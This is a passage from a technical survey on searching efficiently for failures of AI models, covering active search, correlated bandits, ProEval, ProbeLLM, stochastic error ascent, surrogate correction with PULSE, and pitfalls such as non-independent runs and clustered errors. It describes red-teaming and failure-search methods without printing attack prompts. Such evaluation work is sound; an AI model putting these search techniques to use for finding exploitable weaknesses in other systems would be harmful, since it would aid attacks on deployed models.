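Jiang and colleagues also tried separating learning from searching. They labelled a random 5% of the compounds, about 5,000, then checked the 500 that the model rated most likely to be active. This found only 189 active compounds with ECFP4 and 134 with GpiDAPH3, despite using ten times as much data. A random sample contains few active compounds, so most of its labels help little in finding more.

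The number of targets ENS finds early also depends on the budget it plans for. It found 94.5 targets among the first 100 alloys when it planned for 100, but only 89.0 when it planned for 900. In the ECFP4 drug searches, ENS found few targets while it explored the first 200 or so compounds. It then switched to the compounds most likely to be targets, and by the end it had found more than two-step lookahead.

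Planning ahead relies more on the model than greedy search does, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it could hurt results if the model is wrong. The opening example suggests that the risk is sometimes worth taking. Suppose the model is wrong and the ten rewordings fail independently, each with probability 0.25. A tester who starts with the group, and stays with it after a failure, expects to find 1.4 failures, 0.1 fewer than with greedy search. If the model is right, starting with the group gains an expected 0.65 failures over greedy search. But in a search with hundreds of steps, a wrong model can misdirect a large part of the budget.

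### Finding the first failure

Every search in the table began with one known target, but a tester often has none. If the goal is to find at least one failure, the ranking of the two plans in the opening example reverses. Testing five isolated cases finds at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, while starting with the group does so with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.7⁴, or 82%. A tester who would stop at the first failure gains nothing more from learning that the whole group fails.

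As with unstructured cases, the search follows a fixed list until the first failure, because every earlier result is a pass. The tester can write this list in advance by using the model to choose each case on the assumption that all the earlier ones pass. The search succeeds if at least one case on the list is a target.

Adding a case x to a list L raises the chance of success by

Pr(every case in L passes) × p(x | every case in L passes).

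The first factor is the same whichever case comes next, so the greedy choice also raises the chance of success the most. The increase from adding a case x can only shrink as the list grows, because it equals the chance that x fails and everything already on the list passes. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, for these functions, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

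*Efficient nonmyopic batch active search* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a tester who chooses a batch of cases and wants it to contain at least one target. The proof assumes that a pass never makes another case more likely to fail. This assumption seems unnecessary, since the diminishing returns hold for any correlations between the cases.

Greedy search still uses the correlations here. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, a pass lowers the probability that nearby cases fail, so the next choice is a case with no tested neighbours, if there is one. The search therefore spreads out over the pool without a separate rule for exploration.

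Greedy search isn't always best, though. Suppose the model may have any of four hidden weaknesses, independently of one another. Weaknesses 1 and 2 each have a probability of 20%, and weaknesses 3 and 4 each have a probability of 15%. Case A fails if the model has weakness 1 or 2, case B if it has 1 or 3, and case C if it has 2 or 4. With two checks, greedy search starts with A, which has a 36% chance of failing, then tries B or C, for a 46% chance overall of finding a failure. Checking B and C instead covers all four weaknesses and raises that chance to 54%.

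A tester may care more about the number of checks than about the chance of success within a fixed budget. Jiang, Moseley and Garnett (2019), in *Cost effective active search*, study how to find a given number of targets with as few checks as possible. When only one target is needed and at most three checks are allowed, the best first case is the one that maximises

p(x) + (1 − p(x)) × max over x′ of p(x′ | x passes).

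Two-step lookahead normally has another term for what to do after x fails, which isn't needed here because the search ends at that point. The formula can favour a case that is less likely to fail but whose passing would point to a better case to check next. In the example with four weaknesses, the greedy order A, B, C takes 2.18 checks on average and three at most, while the order B, C, A takes 2.14 on average.

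*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) applies search that stops at the first target to a language model's outputs. The model generates responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and a verifier that takes more resources to run checks selected responses until one passes. The aim is to keep the total resources used by these three steps low. An unknown function gives the probability of success at each score, so checking one response also helps to predict the results for others with similar scores. The paper is about finding correct answers, but a tester could use the same procedure with a verifier that looks for failures.

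### A pool that no fast method can search well

When the goal is to find many targets, no comparable guarantee is possible. Jiang and colleagues prove in the 2017 paper that no polynomial-time policy is guaranteed to find any fixed fraction, however small, of the targets that the optimal policy would find. The theorem covers policies that can query the model for the probability that any case is a target, given any real or hypothetical results, with each query counted as one unit of time.

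The proof builds a pool in which a small "secret" set of cases encodes the location of a large "treasure" of targets. Nguyen and Garnett give a version whose size depends on a number m. For m = 8, the pool has 4.3 billion cases and the tester can check 512:

1. About 34 million of the cases form 65,536 groups of 512. One group, chosen at random, consists entirely of targets, and the others contain none. This group is the treasure.
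2. All the other cases are isolated, and each is a target with probability 29%.
3. Among the isolated cases are 256 secret ones, which spell out the number of the treasure group in 16 binary digits.
4. Each digit depends on eight pairs of secret cases. The digit is 1 if an odd number of these pairs contain a target, and 0 otherwise.

Each pair has a 50% chance of containing a target, so knowing the contents of seven pairs gives no information about the digit. The secret cases look the same as the other isolated cases until the tester asks the model about a set that includes at least eight secret cases. The chance that a set of 512 isolated cases includes that many is less than one in 10³⁶.

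The optimal policy has unlimited computing time, so it can query the probability model on every possible set of eight cases and identify the secret ones before checking any cases. It then uses 256 checks to read the secret set and the other 256 on the treasure, finding at least 330 targets in total. A fast policy will almost certainly miss the secret and can do little better than check isolated cases, about 150 of which will be targets.

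Even with billions of cases, the optimal policy finds only about twice as many targets. The ratio grows without limit, but reaches 90 only with a pool of about 10¹⁹ cases. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every probability model. It has little bearing on models in which similar cases tend to have similar results, and Jiang and colleagues leave open which conditions would allow a guarantee.

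Jiang, Moseley and Garnett use a similar construction to prove that any computationally efficient method for finding a set number of targets can need on the order of n^0.16 times as many checks as the optimal policy, where n is the size of the pool.

### Choosing cases in batches

Jiang and colleagues (2018) prove that choosing cases in batches of b, instead of one at a time, can reduce the expected number of targets found by a factor on the order of b/log T, where T is the total number of checks. In the pool they construct, the path to a large set of targets runs through a binary tree, and the result at each branching point shows which way to go next. A tester who checks one case at a time can follow this path, while one who checks in batches must spend many checks on useless branches.

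The loss was much smaller in practice. Jiang and colleagues repeated ten of the drug searches with different batch sizes and a total of 500 checks.

| Batch size | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 270 | 268 | 258 | 240 | 208 |
| Batch version of ENS | 295 | 301 | 291 | 281 | 264 |

Checking cases in five batches of 100 instead of one at a time reduced the number of targets found by 23% for greedy search and 11% for the batch version of ENS. The theorem's formula, taken without any constant, would give a 16-fold reduction. The losses are therefore much smaller than the formula gives, and Jiang and colleagues' statement that they match the linear bound surprisingly well is true only of how they grow with batch size.

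If each agent task takes half an hour, running 500 checks one at a time takes more than ten days. Running them in five batches, with the checks in each batch run in parallel, takes two and a half hours. Most testers would accept an 11% loss to save that much time.

The batch version adds cases one at a time, simulating results for those already in the batch. A simpler method picks a case with ENS, assumes that it passed, updates the model and picks the next. The assumed passes steer later choices away from earlier ones, which makes the batch more varied. With batches of 100, this method found 241 targets. It found only 149 when it assumed failures instead, because these drew the rest of the batch towards the same few places.

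*Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) uses the same batch formulation for SCION, a system that searches for items with a hidden property. The paper points out that a measured value contains more information than the yes-or-no label derived from it. A tester whose judge scores severity could likewise use the scores to update the probability model, while counting only the cases above a threshold as targets.

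### Finding different kinds of failure

ENS counts every target equally, so it can keep checking a group of cases that all fail for the same reason. Nguyen and Garnett's scoring rule discourages this by giving less credit for each further find in a class. Like ENS, their policy, diversity-aware active search, assumes that the tester will use all the remaining checks at once after the next result. Choosing the best final batch is harder than in ENS because the value of a case depends on which other cases are in the batch, so the policy builds the batch one case at a time. It also replaces the expected score with a simpler quantity, the score for the expected number of finds in each class. For any rule with diminishing returns, this quantity is never lower than the expected score.

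Searching for variety can greatly reduce the number of finds. In a search for compounds active against any of nine proteins, ENS found 415 and the diversity-aware policy found 269. But the diversity-aware policy scored 23.4 on the logarithmic score and ENS scored 13.8, less than if ENS had divided its 415 finds evenly among three proteins. The exact reduction in finds is uncertain, because the paper also gives 269, with the same standard error, for a search with 14 proteins, and one of the two figures may be a copying error. The difference was much smaller in a search for papers from nine conferences and journals, where the diversity-aware policy found 434 papers and ENS found 459.

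A developer who wants to know how many different things are wrong with a model should probably accept such a loss, provided they can assign each failure to a known class.

### Learning the policy from examples

ENS becomes slow when the pool contains millions of cases. In *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024) trained a small neural network to imitate ENS's choices. The network scores each case from four numbers: its probability of being a target, the number of checks left, the total probability of its nearest untested neighbours, and how similar those neighbours are to it. The last two help identify cases in the middle of a promising or crowded region.

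The training used small artificial pools, on which ENS is quick to run. In each round, the network ran some searches itself, and the researchers recorded what ENS would have done at every step. They then retrained the network on all the recorded choices. If the network had been trained only on searches by ENS, it would not have learned what to do after its own mistakes.

With 100 checks, the network found almost as many targets as ENS in the four kinds of search where both could run. In a simulated product search among images of clothing, greedy search found 52 targets, the network 86 and ENS 88. The network's advantage over greedy search was smaller in a pool of 6.7 million compounds, where it found 40 active ones and greedy search found 37. The network took about 37 minutes to make each choice in that pool, while ENS would have taken an estimated ten hours.

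Waiting 37 minutes to choose a test case makes sense only if running it is very expensive, but few testers have pools large enough to cause such a wait. With pruning, ENS took about an hour to make 500 choices from 100,000 compounds (roughly seven seconds per choice). A tester with 10,000 prompts can therefore use it directly.

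## Using correlation between test cases

Suppose that 100 of a tester's 10,000 test cases make the model fail, and that one run shows whether a case does. If the tester picks cases at random, finding the first failure takes about 99 runs on average. Now suppose the cases form 100 groups of 100 similar cases, and the tester knows that all the failures make up one group, but not which one. Running one case from each group in turn finds the first failure after about 50 runs on average.

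Knowing the groups only halves this search. The first run has a 1% chance of failing either way, but each passing run now rules out 100 cases instead of one. The groups help much more after the first failure, when the tester can find 99 more by running the rest of that group.

| Failures wanted | Runs in random order | Runs with known groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 50 |
| 10 | 990 | 60 |
| 50 | 4,950 | 100 |
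| 100 | 9,900 | 150 |

A tester who treats the arms as unstructured gets none of this benefit.

Real groups are rarely so uniform. If the 100 failing cases are scattered through one group of 1,000, finding the first failure takes about 95 runs, almost as many as with random choice. After that, another case from the same group has about a 10% chance of failing, compared with 1% for a case picked at random from the whole pool.

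Active search assumes a probability model of the test cases, which the tester has to supply. This model determines which results count as evidence about which other cases.

### Linear bandits

The simplest model describes each case by a list of d numbers, called features, such as its length or whether it is in Polish. Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, studied the search for the best arm when each arm's mean is a weighted sum of its features:

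μᵢ = xᵢᵀθ.

Here xᵢ is the feature list of case i, and θ is a list of d unknown weights that all cases share. Every run gives some information about θ, and therefore about cases the tester has never run.

Let wᵢ be the share of runs that go to case i, and let A = Σ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. After n runs, the least-squares prediction for a case x has variance σ²xᵀA⁻¹x/n, where σ² is the variance of a single result. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that choosing the shares to minimize the largest value of xᵀA⁻¹x in the pool makes that value exactly d, the number of features. The number of runs needed for a given precision therefore grows with d, not with the number of cases.

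Suppose that no case fails more than 5% of the time, and the tester wants to know every failure rate to within a standard error of two percentage points. If the arms are unstructured, this takes up to 119 runs of each case, or 1.19 million runs for a pool of 10,000. With 20 features, it takes about 2,400 runs. The tester can limit these runs to 210 or fewer cases and estimate the failure rates of the rest, nearly 98% of the pool, without running them.

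In this model, the most useful case to run may be one that can't be the worst. Suppose a language model invents facts in 20% of its answers to an English legal question and 25% of its answers to the same question in Polish. For a cooking question, the rates are 1% and 6%. If Polish always adds the same number of percentage points, the tester can measure that increase on the cooking question instead of the legal one. This takes about a fifth as many runs, because results vary less when failures are rare.

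An elimination method would have dropped both cooking questions early. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) points out that BayesGap, an early method for correlated arms, had this weakness because it stopped running any arm that looked suboptimal. Soare and colleagues instead choose runs by how much they reveal about the differences between arms. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) gave an algorithm whose number of runs matches the lower bound for linear models.

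The reduction in runs depends on having few features. A common way to get features from a prompt is a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One of OpenAI's embedding models produces 3,072 numbers per text. With that many features and 10,000 cases, a linear model reduces the number of runs only about threefold. *Pure Exploration in Kernel and Neural Bandits* (2021) therefore compresses the features into a shorter list during the search and allows for the errors this introduces.

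### Similarity graphs and Gaussian processes

Sometimes it is easier to say which cases are similar than to list their features. The tester can then draw a graph in which each case is a point and a line joins each pair of similar cases. The working assumption is that joined cases have similar failure rates. If yᵢ is the observed failure rate of case i after nᵢ runs, one can estimate all the rates together by minimising

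Σ nᵢ(yᵢ − μᵢ)² + γ Σ wᵢⱼ(μᵢ − μⱼ)²,

where the second sum covers the joined pairs, wᵢⱼ measures how similar a pair is, and γ controls how much the similarities count. The solution gives each case a weighted average of its own results and its neighbours' estimates, in which a neighbour counts as much as γwᵢⱼ runs of the case itself. A case with no neighbours is an ordinary unstructured arm.

A Gaussian process goes further and also measures how uncertain each estimate is. The tester starts with an expected score m(x) for every case and a covariance k(x, x′) for every pair, which is large if the two scores tend to be high or low together. After a result y on case a, the expected score of another case x becomes

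m(x) + [k(x, a)/(k(a, a) + σ²)] × (y − m(a)),

and its variance falls from k(x, x) to k(x, x) − k(x, a)²/(k(a, a) + σ²). A case that is uncorrelated with a keeps both its old score and its old variance.

Level-set search uses such a model to find every case whose score is above a threshold λ. In Gotovos and colleagues' 2013 method, each case has a confidence interval, and the searcher classifies the case once its whole interval is above or below λ. This is the thresholding bandit with correlated arms, so one result can be enough to classify many cases, including untried ones.

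### Learning from earlier models

A tester can learn the correlations from models that have already taken the same tests. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) did this for simulated driving and a simulated humanoid robot. Their final agents failed too rarely to provide many examples of failure, so they trained a failure predictor on weaker agents from earlier in training. They used it to choose starting situations for the final agents and found failures in minutes to hours instead of days.

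Bayesian red teaming (Lee et al., 2023) uses a Gaussian process to choose test inputs for language models. It searches for the inputs with the highest scores, so it needs a separate penalty on repeated wording to keep the inputs it finds varied.

ProEval, which Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in April 2026, combines a Gaussian process with results from earlier models. A score of 1 means that a model failed a question and 0 that it passed. If N earlier models have answered the same questions, the expected score of question j is their average score, ûⱼ, and the covariance of questions j and k is

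Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − ûⱼ)(yᵢₖ − ûₖ)/(N − 1),

where yᵢⱼ is the score of model i on question j. Suppose that two of five earlier models failed questions A and B, and the other three failed only question C. The covariance is 0.3 between A and B and −0.3 between A and C. With a noise variance of 0.1, a new model's failure on A raises its expected score on B from 0.40 to 0.85 and lowers its expected score on C from 0.60 to 0.15.

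If no earlier model has answered a question, ProEval compares text embeddings instead. It can use the embeddings unchanged or adapt them with a small network trained on earlier scores.

To choose the next question, ProEval gives each candidate the value

1[μₜ(x) + βσₜ(x) ≥ λ] × σₜ²(x),

where μₜ and σₜ are the current expected score and its standard deviation. The first factor is 1 if the question is likely enough to cause a failure, and 0 otherwise. With β = 0, the question must have at least a 50% chance of scoring above λ. Among the questions that pass this test, the search picks the most uncertain one. Greedy active search would prefer a question with an expected score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, but ProEval prefers one with 0.6 and 0.3, which leads to more varied failures.

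The system can also generate new questions by giving a language model a few of the highest-valued questions as examples and asking for a harder one. Another version also sets a topic, which it picks by treating topics as arms in a bandit problem.

### ProEval's results

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues searched for failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash on yes-or-no reasoning questions from StrategyQA and school maths problems from GSM8K. They switched off the model's randomness and used Gemini 3 Pro to write the new questions. Each search had 100 evaluations. The table shows the share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed and the average number of evaluations to the first failure, for searches using unadapted embeddings.

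| Method | StrategyQA: failure rate, first failure | GSM8K: failure rate, first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of existing questions | 17.3%, 9.3 | 7.0%, 11.7 |
| ProEval, existing questions | 48.0%, 3.0 | 30.0%, 4.0 |
| Random generation | 30.3%, 3.7 | 7.3%, 27.0 |
| ProEval, generation from examples | 40.3%, 3.0 | 27.7%, 4.3 |
| ProEval, generation by topic | 26.0%, 4.3 | 31.3%, 3.3 |

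As in the grouped example, the method helps more with finding many failures than with finding the first. With existing questions, ProEval found its first failure six to eight evaluations sooner than random choice, and it found 23 to 31 more failures over 100 evaluations.

The figures for the first failure are also less reliable. Every number in the table is a whole number or ends in a third or two thirds, which suggests they are averages of three searches, not the ten the paper reports. Random generation had a 7.3% failure rate on maths, so its first failure should take about 14 questions on average, and the reported 27 is probably due largely to bad luck.

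Random generation found failures more often than ProEval's topic version on StrategyQA (30.3% against 26.0%). The 30.3% looks odd, because random generation got failures from Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, only 20.5% of the time. On GPT-5, the topic version with adapted embeddings had a failure rate of 18.9%, compared with 5.1% for random generation.

Adapting the embeddings to earlier models' scores did not help much here, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it lowered the failure rate in five of six comparisons. For existing questions, the experiment also lacks the obvious baseline of starting with the questions that most earlier models failed, so we can't tell how much the Gaussian process improves on that simple method.

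Generated questions raise another problem, because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the answer key. Four of the researchers solved 80 generated questions and found the key right for 90% of them. On the eight questions with a wrong key, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer five times, a different wrong answer twice and the right answer once, though with flawed reasoning. Automatic scoring therefore missed five failures and marked one right answer as a failure. Huang and colleagues conclude that the reported failure rates are lower bounds.

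The paper's examples cast doubt on that conclusion. It presents five maths problems as failures found by ProEval, and at least three of them have no valid answer. In one, a contestant answers 15 questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would mean 3.75 wrong answers. Another implies that the same person is both 25½ and 13⅓ years old. In a third, the solver must find the area left uncovered by four squares without being given their size. No model can answer such questions correctly, so a search that favours failures will also favour broken questions. The check of 80 questions mixed random and guided generation, so it may have understated this problem.

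### Searching near known failures

A tester can also search near known failures without a full probability model. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used this approach to look for gaps in what language models know about the contents of Wikipedia. Their method, stochastic error ascent, searches 28.8 million paragraphs in these steps:

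1. Pick 40 paragraphs spread over 13 broad categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write and reword questions about each paragraph, for a total of 25.
3. Mark a paragraph as an error source if the tested model gets more than half of its questions wrong.
4. For each error source, find the 50 most similar paragraphs, then draw 40 at random from all those found and test them in the same way.
5. Drop an error source if the paragraphs it led to have an average error rate below 50%, then return to step 4.

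Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions, which cost about $30 to write. The error rate averaged 38% over eight models, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier system for building difficult benchmarks. When Song and colleagues replaced the paragraphs similar to past errors with random ones, the error rate barely rose over the 20 rounds, so the similarity helped. Dropping weak error sources improved the results further.

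The search depends heavily on where it starts. If the model lacks knowledge of a subject that covers 0.1% of the paragraphs, a random set of 40 has only a 4% chance of including a paragraph on that subject. If the first set misses it, later rounds can reach it only through a chain of similar errors. Song and colleagues tried to widen the search by training a small model to predict errors, but it was less than 70% accurate on new examples. Finding one error helped locate others nearby, but errors were too irregular for the small model to predict them well elsewhere.

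ProbeLLM reserves part of its search for new topics. Its "micro" branch makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name, while its "macro" branch generates questions on topics unlike those already covered. For the macro branch, the system clusters the existing questions and shows the generator one typical question from each cluster as an example of what to avoid.

Within each branch, the system moves down a tree of test cases by choosing the child v of the current node u with the highest value of

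p̂(v) + β√(log N(u)/N(v)).

Here p̂(v) is the node's ratio of failures to generated questions, and N is the number of questions generated from a node or its descendants. Like the bonus in UCB-E, the second term is larger for nodes that the search has rarely used. However, the usual guarantees don't apply because the mix of questions below a node changes as the tree grows.

In the ProbeLLM paper, Huang and colleagues report failure rates of 71% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on which of five benchmarks supplied the starting questions. The rates for earlier systems were 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR. A high rate could come from many small changes to one failing question, so the number of distinct failure clusters is more informative. For this model, about 240 clustered failures from the existing benchmarks fell into 4 clusters, while about the same number from ProbeLLM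 fell into 19.

It is less clear that the balance between the two branches explains this, because Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the share of macro searches and the error rate.

### Correcting a surrogate model's predictions

The methods so far use predictions only to choose which cases to run. A tester may also want to use predictions in place of runs, for example to estimate how often a model fails on a topic, but this is riskier. If a surrogate model predicts that 10% of the cases fail when only 4% do, adding more predictions won't correct the estimate.

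The tester can correct the predictions by running some cases picked at random. Their results will be six percentage points below the predictions on average, and subtracting this difference from 10% gives the correct 4%. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) builds this correction into a bandit algorithm called PULSE. Its arms are whole models, and the goal is to find the one with the highest accuracy on a benchmark. A tester could use the same correction to find the topic with the highest failure rate.

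PULSE describes each model i and question j by short lists of numbers, uᵢ and vⱼ, and predicts the probability of a correct answer from their dot product, uᵢᵀvⱼ. This is a low-rank model, meaning it represents the whole table of scores with a few numbers per model and per question. PULSE estimates vⱼ from older models' results and a new model's uᵢ from its own results so far.

Before each run, the algorithm fixes its predictions and picks a question at random from those the model has not yet answered. It then estimates the model's total score as the sum of

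- the scores already observed,
- λ times the predicted scores for all the unanswered questions, and
- the new result minus λ times its prediction, multiplied by the number of unanswered questions.

The last term cancels the prediction errors on average, however bad the predictions are. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and the algorithm lowers it when the predictions have been poor. With the ideal weight, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. A correlation of 0.3 therefore reduces the number of runs needed by about 9%, and a correlation of 0.6 reduces it by 36%.

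In searches for the best of 1,000 models, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to pick the right one 95% of the time. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worse at every budget than UCB-E, which uses no predictions. PULSE also has a guarantee on its success probability for a finite number of runs, but like UCB-E's, the guarantee requires one setting to stay within a limit that depends on the unknown hardness H₁.

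The correction works for averages because the tester can randomly sample the test cases being averaged. It can't check a prediction about a single test case. To check that, the tester has to run the case. A tester looking for individual failures can still use a surrogate to choose which cases to run, as long as only failures observed in those runs count. A bad surrogate then wastes evaluations but doesn't add false failures to the list.

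### Earlier models that mislead

Scores from earlier models can make results worse if those models fail in different ways from the new one, a problem called negative transfer. ProEval's clearest example comes from its other task, estimating a model's average failure rate from a few questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on GSM8K, combining 13 questions with earlier models' scores gave an estimate within 1.3 percentage points of the true rate, compared with 4.0 for random sampling. For Gemma 3 12B, whose errors are unlike those of most other models in the study, the same method was off by 29.8 points and random sampling by 6.3.

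Huang and colleagues also tried every pair of earlier models as the source for two target models on GSM8K. Bad pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as good pairs did, and the best pair was different for each target.

To prevent this, ProEval groups models that make similar errors on other benchmarks. It uses only earlier models from the target's group, and gives no estimate if there are fewer than three. In 78 tests, applying this rule meant withholding 17 estimates and reduced the average error from 3.9 percentage points to 2.7. But using all the earlier models gave an average error of 2.8 points with no estimates withheld. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from withholding estimates in the difficult cases, although the median error was slightly lower with grouping.

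The paper also proves a bound on the estimation error, but the bound is useful only when there are more earlier models than questions. The experiments had at most 15 earlier models and between 700 and 2,000 questions.

### When the similarity measure is wrong

The hardness theorem for active search concerns probability models that are correct but too complicated to search quickly. A more common problem is that the model is wrong. Suppose that, in the opening example, each of the 100 groups contains one failing case. If the tester runs one case from each group, they have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If that happens, the similarity model implies that the other 9,900 cases are safe, although 100 of them fail. If a run fails, the tester spends the next 99 runs on the rest of that group and finds no more failures.

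In linear bandits, *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (2021) describes such errors by adding a deviation ηᵢ to each arm's mean:

μᵢ = xᵢᵀθ + ηᵢ.

Suppose that Polish makes the model invent facts more often on legal questions but not on cooking questions. A tester who tests Polish only on the cooking question will conclude that it has no effect. The extra failures on the legal question in Polish are a deviation, and the tester can discover them only by running that question in Polish.

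The paper shows that a method can benefit from the linear structure only if the tester knows how large the deviations can be. If the deviations have no limit, any case could have any failure rate, so a guarantee again requires running every case. If the tester knows that no deviation exceeds two percentage points, a case with a predicted rate of 5% can't fail 20% of the time, and the tester may be able to rule it out without running it.

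Even small deviations from linearity can have large effects. According to *Near Instance Optimal Model Selection for Pure Exploration Linear Bandits* (2021), a search with d features can guarantee an arm whose mean is within about √d times the misspecification level of the best arm's mean. For 20 features and a misspecification level of two percentage points, this is about nine points, ignoring constants. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* notes a similar problem for cumulative regret, where a method that is optimal for linear problems can keep losing at a constant rate on some misspecified ones, however many runs it makes.

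Rare failures make this worse. If one prompt fails 20% of the time while all similar prompts pass, its deviation is nearly its whole failure rate. A model that smooths over neighbouring cases will assign a low probability to this kind of failure.

ProEval's covariance formula has an extreme version of this blind spot. If every earlier model passed a question, the question's expected score and variance are both zero, and no result on another question can change them. The search therefore gives the question a value of zero, even though a developer may most need to know about a failure that no earlier model had. The version with text embeddings avoids this problem, but it must assume that questions with similar wording fail together.

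Huang and colleagues compared models on the same questions and found that the scores of every pair were positively correlated on StrategyQA and on SVAMP, a set of maths word problems. Xu and colleagues searched over translation topics and found that keyword overlap between topics was too weak a signal to help. They also found that the hardest topics were similar for different systems. Both studies suggest that a tester should rely more on an earlier model's failures than on similar subject matter.

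The evidence for correlations between questions is weaker. ProEval illustrates them with five models and shows only the 25 questions with the highest average covariance and the 25 with the lowest. Five models allow only 30 patterns of mixed passes and failures, so many questions will match by chance, and sorting by average covariance places the matching questions together.

A tester can limit the damage from a wrong similarity measure by choosing some cases at random. If 100 of 10,000 cases fail and the tester has 1,000 runs, using 200 of them on random cases gives an 87% chance of finding at least one failure, however the failures are arranged. The tester can also compare those 200 results with the surrogate's predictions to judge how far to trust the surrogate in the other 800 runs.

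## Other ways in which evaluation results are not independent

If a tester runs a case 59 times and every run passes, they can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. This holds only if each run is an independent sample from the system people will use and the judge marks it correctly. Otherwise the 59 passes are weaker evidence, sometimes no better than a single pass.

### Repeated runs that give the same answer

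A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each word. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely next word, so in principle every run of a prompt gives the same output, and 59 passes on that prompt provide no more evidence than one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, using the example of a true-or-false question. At temperature zero, the model always gives whichever answer had a probability above one half. A wrong answer with a probability of 20% therefore never appears in the test, although users at the normal temperature still get it one time in five.

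Model outputs still vary somewhat at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of a large open model at this setting. The runs became identical only when the lab used software whose calculations don't depend on how the server groups requests.

This leftover variation is a poor substitute for random sampling. According to *M-GATE* (2026), it affects only the few items on which the model gives two options nearly equal probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such numerical differences matter for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and are negligible near 0 or 1. These differences will therefore almost never produce a rare failure that starts with an unlikely word.

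A cache that returns stored answers causes the same problem, and so does reusing random seeds. If a case fails 5% of the time and 59 runs use only ten different seeds, the chance of seeing a failure is 40% instead of 95%. Runs within one conversation are also not independent, because a model will probably refuse again if its earlier refusal is in the context.

Repeated answers also invalidate the stopping rules of fixed-confidence search. In Track-and-Stop's test, evidence grows with the number of runs, so one stored failure returned 100 times looks like strong evidence of a failure rate near 100%.

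A tester can check whether repeated runs are independent by asking for the same long piece of free text several times. If the outputs are identical, the cause is probably a cache, a fixed seed or a temperature of zero. Identical short refusals are weak evidence of this, since independent runs often produce the same short sentence. The tester can fix the problem by using the temperature that users will have and starting a new conversation with a new seed for every run.

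### Near-duplicate test cases

A surrogate model can predict untested cases because results on similar cases are correlated, but that correlation also means each result adds less information. Suppose a tester writes ten paraphrases of each of 100 requests and runs each once. A request that fails in one wording will often fail in the others, so the 1,000 results contain less information than results from 1,000 unrelated requests would.

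The design effect measures the loss. If single results have variance σ² and correlation ρ within a group of k, the variance of a group's total is

kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = kσ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect. An average of n grouped results is only as precise as an average of n/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 evaluations give the same precision as about 182 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.3 times the value calculated by assuming independence.

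Grouping affects claims about averages, such as the prevalence of failing cases or the failure rate of a topic. When topics are the arms, an elimination method that ignores the grouping can drop the worst topic because one or two of its requests happened to pass. Grouping doesn't affect a guarantee about a single paraphrase, because the runs of that paraphrase are still independent.

Miller brought the standard correction, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to language model evaluation. For every pair of results in the same group, it adds the product of their deviations from the mean to the usual variance calculation. The maths benchmark MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and clustering made its standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. For the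 reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, so the questions are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. The correlation varies so much between benchmarks that testers should measure it instead of assuming a value.

Repeated runs of the same question also form groups, so K answers to each of N questions are not KN independent results, as Miller points out. *evalci* (2026), a software library, now groups results by question and by repeated run. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises in its full title against using the central limit theorem for error bars with fewer than a few hundred data points. By that standard, 1,000 evaluations that are worth 182 independent ones may be too few. Rare failures make the problem worse because a sample with no failures gives a standard error of zero, with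 or without clustering.

The design effect also isn't enough to calculate the chance of missing every failure. Suppose the average failure rate is 1%. If the 1,000 evaluations were really 182 independent ones, the chance of seeing no failure would be 16%. But if half of the groups, chosen at random, give ten copies of one result and the rest give ten independent results, the correlation is still 0.5 and the chance is only 0.4%.

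When a test set contains many paraphrases of each request, a tester should run one version of every request before running a second version of any. Reports should give the number of distinct requests that failed as well as the number of prompts that failed.

### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Rerunning a flagged case can't expose a mistake that the judge makes every time. In the earlier example, where the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, suppose all the false flags come from 1% of the harmless cases. Then about five in six reported cases are harmless, compared with at most one in 20 when false flags are independent.

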